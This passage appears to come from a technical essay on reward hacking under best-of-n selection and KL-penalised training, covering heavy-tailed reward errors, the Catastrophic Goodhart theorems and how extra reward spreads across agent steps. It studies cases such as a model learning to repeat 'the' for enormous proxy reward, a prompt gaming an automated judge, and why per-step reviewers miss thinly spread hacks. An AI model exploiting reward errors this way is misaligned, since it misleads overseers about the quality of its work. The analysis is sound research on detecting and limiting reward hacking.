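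Gui and colleagues trained models to reproduce best-of-8 sampling on a dialogue dataset, which gives some evidence of how well training can imitate selection. Fine-tuning on only the best of the eight replies barely improved on the reference model, although in theory its optimum is the best-of-8 distribution. A method that also used the worst of the eight did much better, reaching a high win rate with little change in reply length. They also found large differences in reply length between models that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. Two policies with the same divergence from the reference policy can therefore behave quite differently, so a matching divergence is only limited evidence that selection and training produce the same shift.

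Training may stop well short of its optimum. One commenter on the blog post expected that, at the modest amounts of optimisation then usual, almost any method that limits how fast the policy changes would work, even without the explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. The derivation doesn't apply directly to runs that stop early, because the resulting policy need not be a tilt. Buck instead based the claim that the methods behave alike in practice on Gao and colleagues' experiments, which found a similar relationship between proxy and true reward under both methods.

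### One enormous score

LawrenceC's million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, separate the two methods much more sharply than the three-output example does. The adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000 comes up about once in 10,000 draws when a company keeps scores above 99. The ordinary sentences that pass average 99.5. To give ordinary sentences the same average, a tilt needs $\beta = 0.5$. The total weight of the ordinary sentences is then

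$$10^6 \times \frac{1}{100}\int_0^{100} e^{2r}\,dr \;\approx\; 5{,}000\; e^{200},$$

and the adversarial sentence alone has a weight of $e^{200{,}000}$. The tilt returns it practically every time.

A weaker tilt doesn't solve the problem, as the table shows.

| Procedure | Average score of ordinary sentences | Chance of the adversarial sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep scores above 99 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
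| Best-of-200 | 99.5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Tilt, $\beta = 0.5$ | 99.5 | practically 1 |
| Tilt, $\beta = 7{,}240$ | 50.1 | 1 in 2 |
| Tilt, $\beta = 21{,}700$ | 50.04 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tilt, $\beta = 0.5$, scores capped at 100 | 99.5 | 1 in 5,000 |

With a penalty strong enough to keep the adversarial sentence rare, training barely changes how often the model writes ordinary ones. This is because the penalty for a sentence grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A model that always writes a one-in-a-million sentence diverges by 13.8 nats, which at $\beta = 0.5$ is a penalty of about 7 points of reward, while the adversarial sentence gains nearly 100,000. LawrenceC thought it "very tricky (if not impossible)" to choose a penalty that avoids this problem.

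This objection to treating the methods as interchangeable is serious but narrow. LawrenceC raised it as an exception to a claim that seemed otherwise correct, and noted that clipping the reward removes it. With scores capped at 100, the tilt returns the adversarial sentence as often as best-of-200 does. Training on percentiles would also remove the exception.

Selection is safe here only because $n$ is small. Best-of-700,000 returns the adversarial sentence about half the time, and best-of-10-million almost always does. Actual training may be safer than the ideal tilt, since it reinforces only outputs it has sampled and might never sample a one-in-a-million sentence. That protection fails if similar but more common sentences also score well, because training can then move gradually toward the adversarial one.

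### Weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds a third method to the comparison, rewriting a model's prompt until its outputs score well. The paper supports Buck's refusal to rank the methods, though with mathematics and published observations rather than new experiments on language models.

One of its results is that if the error always lies within a range of width $M$, a policy with divergence $d$ from the reference policy raises the average error by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. The bound is the same whether the shift comes from changing the weights, selecting outputs or prompting, but it is not very useful. The average error can't rise by more than $M$ in any case, so the bound adds no information once $d$ reaches 2 nats, and the usual formula gives best-of-20 a divergence slightly above that.

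Moving further does not necessarily mean more hacking, either. Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, but the proxy wrongly gives one of them a reward of 1. Moving the policy 0.28 nats away from that output lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15, while moving it only 0.013 nats towards that output raises the average error to 0.40. One method's worst case is certain to be at least as bad as another's only if the first method can produce every policy that the second can. Whether training can produce every policy that prompting can, for example, depends on the model and the training method.

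A second example uses a flawed proxy to compare the methods on five outputs. The most common output is worthless, and the best one, with a true reward of 0.9, has a probability of 0.16. The proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, so the average true reward starts at 0.31, rises at first and then falls as optimisation gets stronger. A tilt, which stands in for training, raises it to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Best-of-n peaks at 0.68, with $n = 8$, and then falls towards 0.10. A restricted family of distributions, which stands in for prompting, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate fully on the rare outputs.

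When the proxy instead overrates the common, worthless output, all three methods can exploit the error. The tilt and best-of-n get worse from the start, and the prompting family falls to a true reward of 0.04 at its full budget. Where the error lies matters more here than which method is used. Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts behave like the restricted family, so we can't conclude from this example that prompting is safer or more dangerous in practice.

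Much of the paper's evidence about prompts comes from Wahi's earlier work on self-improving agents. In one deployed system, a prompt revision raised an automated judge's approval rate for a model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. On a set of 47 contract-analysis cases, the pass rate was 100% with an exploit and 68.1% without one. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules, which Wahi treats as a loss of capability, not an exploit. The prompt revision shows that reward hacking can occur without training or selection. But Wahi's observations were not a controlled comparison of the methods, and they are weak evidence of how often prompt revisions cause hacking.

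Many systems combine the methods, and each method's limit then applies only to its own step. Best-of-$n$ can multiply a behaviour's probability by at most $n$ relative to the model and prompt that generate the drafts, not the original model. If a new prompt raises the share of abusive drafts from one in a million to one in 10,000, best-of-100 could send abuse in up to one in 100 replies.

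## The case that extreme scores are mostly errors in the reward

The bounds on selection and training limit how much more likely a bad output can become, but they don't determine how much of a very high score is deserved. That depends on how the proxy reward $U = V + X$ divides between the true reward $V$ and the error $X$.

A commenter on the blog post *on the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes two possible sources of the error. The scoring model may reward things nobody wants, such as ways of tricking the rater, or it may miss things people do want, perhaps because they never came up in its training data. On the pessimistic view, a company that selects for extreme $U$ mostly gets extreme $X$. Whether this happens depends on how fast large values of $V$ and $X$ become rare, and on whether the two are related.

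### Normal errors take a fixed share

Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u.$$

This is the simplest case of the Regressional Goodhart Identity, which is *Catastrophic Goodhart*'s name for a result from Gao and colleagues' paper. If $V$ has a standard deviation of 2 and $X$ has a standard deviation of 1, true reward makes up 80% of any score on average. The best of 1,000 drafts scores about 7.2, of which 5.8 is true reward and 1.4 is error. If the standard deviations are swapped, the same score is 1.4 true reward and 5.8 error.

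So extreme scores can be mostly error even in this mild setting. But the share of error is the same at every score, and more selection always raises the true reward. Independent normal errors therefore can't produce over-optimisation, though they do make the selected outputs worse than their scores suggest. An exponential tilt splits the gain in the same proportion, since it raises the mean of $V$ by $\lambda\sigma_V^2$ and the mean of $X$ by $\lambda\sigma_X^2$.

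### What changes when the error has a heavier tail

A simpler example shows why the tails of the error distribution matter. Suppose half of all drafts are bad, with $V = 0$, and half are good, with $V = 2$, and the error $X$ is independent of $V$. The company keeps drafts whose score, $V + X$, is above $t$. A good draft passes if $X > t-2$ and a bad one if $X > t$, so the ratio of good to bad drafts among those kept is $P(X > t-2)/P(X > t)$. The table gives the average true reward of the kept drafts for three kinds of error.

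| Threshold $t$ | Power-law error, $P(X>x) = 1/x^2$ | Exponential error, $P(X>x) = e^{-x}$ | Standard normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.76 | 2.00 |

A normal error is about 80 million times as likely to exceed 8 as to exceed 10, so nearly every draft that passes a threshold of 10 is a good one. For a power-law error, the ratio is only 1.56, so being good hardly helps a draft pass, and the drafts that pass are almost as mixed as before selection. Mild selection still helps in the power-law column, but strong selection removes the gain.

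Theorem 5 of *Catastrophic Goodhart* generalises the power-law column. It assumes that $V$ and $X$ are independent, that $V$ has a finite mean, and that $X$ is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. If the sum of two independent subexponential draws is enormous, almost always just one of them is. The theorem also needs the tail of $V$ to be thinner than that of $X$ by a factor of $t^p$ for some $p > 1$. Under these conditions,

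$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

The proof uses the same ratio as the example. Conditioning on a score of at least $t$ multiplies the density of $V$ at each value $v$ by $P(X > t-v)/P(X > t)$, up to a constant. For ordinary values of $v$, this ratio approaches 1 as $t$ grows, so that part of the distribution approaches what it was before conditioning. Most of the proof rules out the other ways to reach a high score. A moderately large $V$ together with a moderately large $X$ is less likely than one very large error, and a $V$ close to $t$ is too rare because $V$ has a thinner tail than $X$.

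Theorem 6 covers an error $X$ with very thin tails, for which $P(X > t+1)/P(X > t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. If $V$ is independent of $X$, has a finite mean and has no upper limit, the average $V$ among outputs that pass the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. This is because, for any level $c$, outputs with $V$ above $c+1$ need at least one unit less error to pass than outputs with $V$ below $c$, which makes them arbitrarily many times more likely to pass when the threshold is high enough.

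The theorem doesn't establish how fast true reward grows with the score, though. If the error is standard normal and the true reward $V$ has density proportional to $e^{-v^4}$, an output with a score of 100 has a true reward of about 2.9, and one with a score of 1,000 has about 6.3. True reward grows without limit but makes up a shrinking share of the score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso also checked the pattern for best-of-n with simulated rewards, running 100 trials for each $n$ up to 65,536. They gave $V$ a standard deviation of 2 and, where possible, $X$ a standard deviation of 1, so that ordinary variation in the score came mostly from quality. With normal errors, true reward rose steadily with $n$. With heavy-tailed errors from lognormal or Student t distributions, true reward peaked at an $n$ of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined in five of six cases. In the sixth, it peaked at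 a much larger $n$. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, true reward never rose much above zero. Many practical uses of best-of-n keep $n$ at or below the values where the decline began in those five cases.

### The borderline case of exponential tails

Exponential tails count as light, but they are too thick for Theorem 6. Suppose that $X$ is exponential with rate 1, so $P(X>x) = e^{-x}$, and $V$ is exponential with rate 2, so its mean is 0.5. For independent $V$ and $X$, integrating gives

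$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > t] = \frac{2 - (t + 1.5)\,e^{-t}}{2 - e^{-t}}.$$

The average true reward of the outputs that pass is 0.66 at a threshold of 1, 0.82 at 2 and 0.98 at 5, and it never exceeds 1. At a threshold of 10, the outputs that pass have an average true reward of 1 and an average error of 10, and raising the threshold further increases only the error.

The ceiling follows from the ratio $P(X > t-v)/P(X > t)$, which for this error equals $e^v$ at any threshold $t$ above $v$. Selecting for an extreme score therefore tilts the distribution of $V$ with $\lambda = 1$, however high the threshold, which turns an exponential with rate 2 into one with rate 1. If the rates are swapped, the average error levels off at 1 and true reward makes up the rest of the score. If the rates are equal, each makes up half the score on average.

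### What light tails promise under a KL penalty

Theorem 4 is an encouraging claim about penalised training. It states that if $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent and $V$ has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected true reward goes to infinity as $\beta$, the weight on the divergence penalty, falls to zero. The last step of the published proof seems to assume this conclusion, but a short argument proves a slightly weaker version. Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Since $e^{\lambda(V+X)} = e^{\lambda V}e^{\lambda X}$, tilting by the proxy reward tilts $V$ and $X$ separately, so $V$ has the same distribution as if training had used the true reward with the same $\beta$. The error makes the policy diverge further from the reference but does not lower the expected true reward. If the tilted distribution exists for every $\lambda$, the mean of $V$ grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to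 zero.

Theorem 4 requires the tilt to exist, and with the exponential error above, it exists only for $\lambda$ below 1, or $\beta$ above 1. The tilted mean of $V$ is $1/(2-\lambda)$ and that of $X$ is $1/(1-\lambda)$, so at $\lambda = 0.99$ they are about 0.99 and 100. At $\lambda = 1$ there is no optimum, because policies can make the training objective arbitrarily high. Since $\beta$ can't be taken to zero in this example, Theorem 4 needs much thinner tails than "light-tailed" suggests.

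For a real language model the tilt always exists, but the promise still fails. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely outputs whose $V$ and $X$ come from these two exponential distributions. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the single highest-scoring output. That output would score about 29, with a true reward of about 1 and an error of about 28.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

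When the error is heavy-tailed, no tilt exists at any strength, and the worst-case guarantee for penalised training gives no bound. Theorem 1 of *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that this is a weakness of the KL penalty itself and not just of the proof. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are other distributions with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

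The construction is simple. Choose a high threshold $t$ and make outcomes above it more likely, by the same factor for each, until their total probability is $c/t$. Those outcomes are all worth more than $t$, so they add at least $c$ to the mean. If $\bar F(t)$ is their original probability, the divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed distribution, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the divergence goes to zero while the gain remains. The next table applies the construction to the power-law error with $\bar F(t) = 1/t^2$, which has a mean of 2. Here we increase the probability to $t^{-0.8}$ instead of $c/t$ so that the mean also grows.

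| Threshold | Original probability of exceeding it | New probability | New mean | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.004 | 10 | 0.03 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-12}$ | 0.000016 | 34 | 0.0002 |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-24}$ | $2.5\times10^{-10}$ | 504 | $8\times10^{-9}$ |

Raising the mean of a standard normal distribution from 0 to 10, by contrast, requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. Theorem 2 states that for a light-tailed distribution, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the gain in the mean approaches zero as the divergence does.

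Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. The construction raises the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on the text's reward. Next-token probabilities that produce this distribution always exist, because reward depends only on the finished text and adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. If true reward is light-tailed, the policy's true reward must return to the reference level as the divergence vanishes, however high its proxy reward climbs. The paper calls this *catastrophic Goodhart*, though the theorem describes a policy that is no better than the reference, not one that is harmful.

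The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and his co-authors think that ordinary penalised training on a heavy-tailed reward would more likely send both the reward and the divergence to infinity, which might still let true reward grow. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. In their informal model, a policy can adjust the quality of its replies, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy gains more proxy reward by giving up quality to make room for larger errors than by exploiting errors less often.

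They tested this on a small language model, Pythia 1B, with a target of 0.5 for the divergence. A reward model supplied the "true" reward, and the proxy reward was the true reward plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that grew with the number of times "the" appeared. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather often. Later it wrote the word over and over, and the proxy reward passed a billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it occurs.

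A different penalty can also close the loophole. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha$ above 1 is

$$D_\alpha(q\,\|\,\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The power $\alpha$ penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. At order 2, the penalties for the three rows of the table above are 2.8, 5.5 and 11 nats, so the penalty rises with the mean instead of vanishing. The best policy at order 2 multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to how far its reward exceeds some threshold. For the curt, adequate and thorough replies plus the one-in-a-million freak reply with a reward of 20, a threshold of 0 gives the freak reply a probability of about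 1 in 25,000, compared with more than 99% under the exponential tilt with $\lambda = 1$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding the Rényi divergence also bounds the average proxy reward when the chance of the reward exceeding $t$ falls roughly like $e^{-t^\theta}$, even for $\theta$ below 1, where the tail is heavy. The theorem does not cover power laws, whose tails are heavier still. For the rewards it does cover, they also show that the average score of best-of-n grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, and conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem. But both results bound only the proxy reward, and a modest proxy reward can still be mostly error. Heavy tails remain an open problem for the KL penalty itself. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with a misspecified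 reward model, but assumes light-tailed noise.

### Errors that depend on quality

Theorems 4 to 6 all require the error to be independent of true reward. A counterexample in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that it is not enough for errors to be *unbiased*, meaning that they average zero at every level of quality. The commenter who gave the two readings of the error had hoped it would be.

In the counterexample, an output's quality $V$ is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for mediocre outputs, those with $V$ between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. This could happen if the scoring model rates excellent and terrible replies correctly but gives erratic scores to the padded, plausible ones in between. An output can get a very high score either because it is exceptional or because it is mediocre and has a large positive error. The second is far more common because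 the error has a standard deviation of 2, while quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold on the score | Share of outputs kept | Average true reward | Average for the same share if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.41 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4 in 10 million | 0.57 | 5.1 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 lowers the average true reward, so over-optimisation occurs here even though every error is normal or zero. As the threshold rises further, the average approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states. With a thin-tailed error, the better mediocre outputs are still more likely to pass the threshold, so the outputs that pass eventually concentrate near the upper edge of the band. A heavy-tailed error in the same band would give a limit of 0. The paper's point still holds, because the average true reward would grow without limit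 if the error were independent of true reward, whereas here it can't exceed 1 in the limit.

Penalised training has the same problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true and a spurious part and shows that the spurious part multiplies the ideal tilt by an extra factor. This factor depends on how the spurious part varies at each level of true quality. If it varies in the same way at every level, the factor cancels, as in the short argument for Theorem 4. In the counterexample, the factor is $e^{2\lambda^2}$ for mediocre outputs and 1 for the rest. At $\lambda = 2$, this multiplies the odds of a mediocre output by nearly 3,000 and lowers the average true reward from 2 to 0.49.

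*Catastrophic Goodhart* also favours dependence as the explanation for a conflict with earlier experiments. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation, which light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause, yet the reward models that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso measured looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with high error may have features that people actively dislike. They can't rule out that Gao and colleagues' reward models, which OpenAI had trained, had heavier tails.

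### Whether the best-rated answers can also be the most useful

In the comments under Buck's post, davidad and Erik Jenner disagreed about very strong selection, and their disagreement concerns a kind of dependence that these formulas leave out. True reward and ratings may both have a maximum, and the question is whether one answer can reach both. davidad described extremal Goodhart in terms of which combinations of true reward and rating are possible. He expected these to form something close to a full rectangle, in which the highest-rated answers range from useless to maximally useful.

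davidad allowed for one exception, truths that people can't be convinced of. An answer that denies such a truth would beat an honest one at the highest level of approval. davidad was willing to accept those answers for near-term purposes, expecting few such truths to matter, but not in a system that would permanently decide what humanity values.

Jenner worries that raters prefer answers they can follow. This can cause errors even when true answers are convincing. Suppose a simple false answer earns a 10 and the true answer, which is more complicated, earns a 9.8. No answer is then both true and top-scoring, so filtering for the highest reward and training for it both favor the false answer.

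Even a full rectangle would not prove davidad right, because selection returns answers in proportion to how common they are. Suppose that 1 answer in 100,000 is both useful and perfectly rated, and 9 in 100,000 are false and perfectly rated. Keeping only perfectly rated answers then gives a useful one 10% of the time. The result depends on the proportion of useful answers among those with top ratings, and neither commenter offered evidence about that.

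### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models in 2024, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. One test scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. In another, Starling scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had written after five random starting tokens.

The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and included an outlier, but the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for detecting power-law tails, was consistent with a light tail. The paper's text and plots are inconsistent about which model scored some of the random sequences. The result for the chatbot's texts matters most because no company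 would use random tokens as its reference policy.

It is hard to learn much about the far tail from samples of this size, so the study also ran an automated search for token sequences with very high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot had almost no chance of writing it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chatbot. The search therefore found only a modest and extraordinarily rare reward, without the huge and less rare rewards that make heavy-tailed errors a problem.

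These measurements are mild evidence against the pessimistic view, but only for two reward models that are now old. A sample of 16,000 texts is too small to measure the frequency of events rarer than about one in 16,000, or just under 10 nats, and LawrenceC's point was that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences beyond 30 nats. The study also measured the tail of the score, not of the error. A light-tailed score makes a light-tailed error likely, because heavy tails in quality and error would have to cancel almost exactly to produce one. But a light-tailed score doesn't establish whether the error depends on quality, and the counterexample works even with normally distributed errors.

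Later work hasn't filled these gaps. Zhang and colleagues note that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them, for example by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. With such rewards and a KL penalty, a higher proxy reward did not reliably mean a higher score from a stronger reward model. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave a steadier relationship. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate a tail for each prompt, but they scale rewards between 0 and 1, so a "heavy tail" there means that many responses score close to the maximum.

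Capping the reward removes heavy tails, and programs that learn Atari games commonly train on score changes clipped to between −1 and 1. Capping works poorly when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. A trading program with a capped reward would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A cap does little harm for customer service replies, where a draft can only be so good, but it doesn't stop mediocre drafts from scoring too well.

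## Whether a high total comes from many small shifts or one extreme step

The tails of the reward also affect where in a long output the extra score comes from. Suppose that a company's agent handles a complaint in $T = 100$ actions, such as looking up an order or writing a message. Each action earns its own reward, so the total is $R = r_1 + \dots + r_T$, and for now the rewards are independent draws from a single distribution $p$. If the company keeps a run because its total is unusually high, every action may have gone slightly better than usual, or one action may have earned a huge reward while the other 99 were ordinary. A reviewer checking for reward hacking has to look in different places in these two cases.

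### Light tails and the tilted step

Cramér's theorem, the basic result of large deviation theory, gives the rate at which high averages become rare as runs get longer. For a level $a$ above the ordinary mean reward,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} -\frac{1}{T}\log P(R \ge aT) = I(a), \qquad I(a) = \inf_{q:\ \mathbb{E}_q[r]\,\ge\, a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The probability of averaging $a$ or more over $T$ steps is therefore roughly $e^{-T\,I(a)}$, where $I(a)$ is the smallest KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ among single-step distributions $q$ with mean reward $a$. For light-tailed rewards, the minimizing $q$ is usually an exponential tilt of $p$, with the tilt parameter $\lambda$ chosen to make the mean reward $a$.

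*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) gives a short proof that $P(R \ge aT) \le e^{-T\,I(a)}$ for any $T$. Keeping only the runs with $R \ge aT$ is threshold conditioning, so its divergence is $-\log P(R \ge aT)$. Because the steps are independent under the reference policy, this total is at least the sum of the individual steps' divergences, and the average step's divergence is at most $1/T$ of it. The average step also has a mean reward of at least $a$, so its divergence is at least $I(a)$. The total is therefore at least $T\,I(a)$, which gives the bound.

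The other half of the argument starts by tilting every step until its mean is just above $a$. By the law of large numbers, nearly every run then reaches $aT$, and the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the original is about $T\,I(a)$ nats. Of all distributions that guarantee $R \ge aT$, the conditioned one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, so its divergence can be hardly any larger than $T\,I(a)$.

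These two halves also determine what the surviving runs look like. Their distribution diverges from the original by about $I(a)$ nats per step, and only the tilted distribution reaches a mean of $a$ with so little divergence, so each step must nearly follow the tilted distribution. This is the *Gibbs conditioning principle* from statistical mechanics. It describes one step, or a few steps together, but not the whole run, because the totals of the surviving runs vary much less than the totals of $T$ independent tilted draws would.

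Suppose each of the 100 actions is a message that is curt, adequate or thorough, with the same rewards (0, 1 and 2) and probabilities (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) as the replies in the earlier example. An ordinary run has a total reward of about 50, and the best of 1,000 runs has about 73. A tilt with $\lambda \approx 0.44$ gives the same average as the best run, about 0.73 per message. In that run, the share of thorough messages rises from 10% to about 19%, and the share of curt ones falls from 60% to about 46%. Ordinary runs contain the same kinds of message in different proportions.

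### How the shift depends on the number of runs and steps

The shift in each step's reward can be calculated exactly when the rewards are independent and normally distributed. If each has mean 0 and variance 1, the total of 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10. The best of 1,000 runs has a total of about 32 on average, or 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so its rewards are about 0.32 higher per step. Their spread hardly changes. The largest of the 100 rewards averages 2.5 in an ordinary run and only 2.8 in the best run.

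For large $n$, the winner of best-of-$n$ is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations up, which gives

$$\text{shift per step} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\log n}{T}}.$$

At $n = 1{,}000$ and $T = 100$, this approximation gives 0.37, which is a little too high because its accuracy improves only slowly as $n$ grows. Making runs four times as long halves the shift, while going from a thousand runs to a million raises it only from 0.32 to 0.49. To keep the shift at a fixed size $\delta$ as runs get longer, $n$ has to grow roughly like $e^{\delta^2 T/2}$.

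| Steps per run | Runs needed, on average, to find one with a shift of 0.32 per step |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 |
| 400 | 13 billion |
| 1,000 | $4 \times 10^{23}$ |

The first half of Yu's proof also gives a bound that doesn't require rewards to be normal or even light-tailed. Best-of-1,000 has a total divergence of at most 5.9 nats, so over 100 independent steps the average step diverges by at most 0.059 nats. Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence into a limit on how much any event's probability can change. It implies that for any test a reviewer applies to one randomly chosen step, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 17 percentage points. With 10,000 steps, the limit is 1.7 points.

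When steps are light-tailed, reviewing each one separately doesn't help much in catching a reward hack. Suppose the scoring model wrongly awards a point for each flattering sentence, and 10% of the sentences in ordinary drafts are flattering. An ordinary draft of 100 sentences contains about 10 of them, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts contains about 21. The reviewer would accept any of those 21 sentences in an ordinary draft. The hack is visible only in the count, since fewer than one ordinary draft in 1,000 has 21 or more. To catch it, the reviewer has to know what to count and how often it occurs in the reference policy's outputs.

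Unlike best-of-$n$, an exponential tilt shifts each step by the same amount however long the run is. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* points out that tilting whole runs by their total reward is the same as tilting each step separately, because $e^{\lambda R}$ is the product of the factors $e^{\lambda r_t}$. With normal rewards of variance 1, each step's mean reward rises by $\lambda$. A tilt with $\lambda = 0.32$ produces a KL divergence of 5 nats over 100 steps and 51 nats over 1,000. So if a company trains with the same KL penalty on tasks ten times as long, and the rewards add up, the ideal policy shifts each step as much as before. Best-of-$n$ would need the very large $n$ in the last row of the table to match that shift. To hold the total divergence constant, the company would have to raise the penalty weight $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

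### Selecting at every step

The company could also select during the run, drawing $n$ candidates for each action and keeping the one with the highest reward before moving on. This uses the same number of draws as best-of-$n$ on whole runs but changes the distribution far more. Each step can become up to $n$ times as likely, so a whole run can become up to $n^T$ times as likely. The table compares these two methods with a compromise that selects blocks of ten steps, for 100 normal steps and $n = 1{,}000$.

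| What the company selects | Shift per step | Gain in total | Largest factor for a whole run | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole runs | 0.32 | 32 | $10^3$ | 5.9 |
| Blocks of 10 steps | 1.02 | 102 | $10^{30}$ | 59 |
| Single steps | 3.24 | 324 | $10^{300}$ | 591 |

All three rows use 100,000 draws of a step. Even best-of-2 at every step, which uses only 200 draws, gains 56 on average. Finding a whole run that good would take about 120 million runs. Best-of-$n$'s protection against rare disasters weakens just as quickly, as it did for the quantilizer that chose each day's action separately.

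*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses the same contrast for steps with rewards between 0 and 1, where the score is the average over $m$ steps. It proves that the best of $n$ whole sequences is unlikely to beat the ordinary average by more than about $\sqrt{\log n/(2m)}$, so the number of sequences needed for a gain of $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially in $m\varepsilon^2$. If each step succeeds or fails with equal probability, finding a sequence with a 70% success rate takes about 25,000 draws for 100 steps and about $10^{37}$ for 1,000 steps. Selecting the best of $n$ draws at each step instead raises the success rate to $1 - (1-\mu)^n$, where $\mu$ is the ordinary rate. With $\mu = 0.5$, two draws per step give a 75% success rate at any sequence length.

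Making the selection softer doesn't remove the problem. The number of samples that soft best-of-$n$ needs depends, as before, on $V$, the relative variance of the exponential weights. If a single step has relative variance $v$, a run of $T$ independent steps has

$$1 + V = (1+v)^T.$$

The paper's formula for this case raises $v$ to the power $T$, which would make long sequences easier to handle whenever $v$ is below 1, contrary to the paper's conclusion. For the three kinds of message with $\beta = 1$, $v$ is 0.78, so for 100 messages $V$ is about $10^{25}$. The proven bound becomes small only when the number of runs is well above that. Any way of picking one of $n$ runs can produce a divergence of at most $\log n$, and the tilt is 30 nats away, so the company would need at least trillions of runs.

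A practical drawback of selecting at every step is that the scoring model has to evaluate every candidate for each step. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that its additive model resembles the setting of process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. It also warns that a language model's tokens are certainly not independent and that real rewards are almost certainly not additive. Its numbers therefore indicate how the two methods scale, but they can't be used to estimate how many samples a particular language model needs.

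### Heavy tails and the single big jump

For a heavy-tailed step, no tilt exists and $I(a)$ is zero at every level $a$, by the same construction that gave unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence. Cramér's theorem still holds, but it implies only that high averages become rare more slowly than exponentially, so we need a different theorem to describe the surviving runs.

Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations of their Sum*, prove a theorem for subexponential steps, a slightly narrower class than heavy-tailed steps that *Catastrophic Goodhart* also uses. When a run's total is above a very high threshold, the $T-1$ steps other than the largest follow almost exactly the distribution they had before selection. The largest step behaves like an ordinary step that happened to exceed the threshold by itself. It is equally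 likely to occur anywhere in the run, and its size is almost independent of the other steps.

For example, let $P(r > x) = 1/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$, a Pareto distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. The total over 100 steps has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 8.7. Suppose the company wants a total of 200.

- One step can supply the whole excess if its reward is about 51.5 and the other 99 steps are ordinary. The probability is about $100 \times 51.5^{-3}$, or 7 in 10,000.
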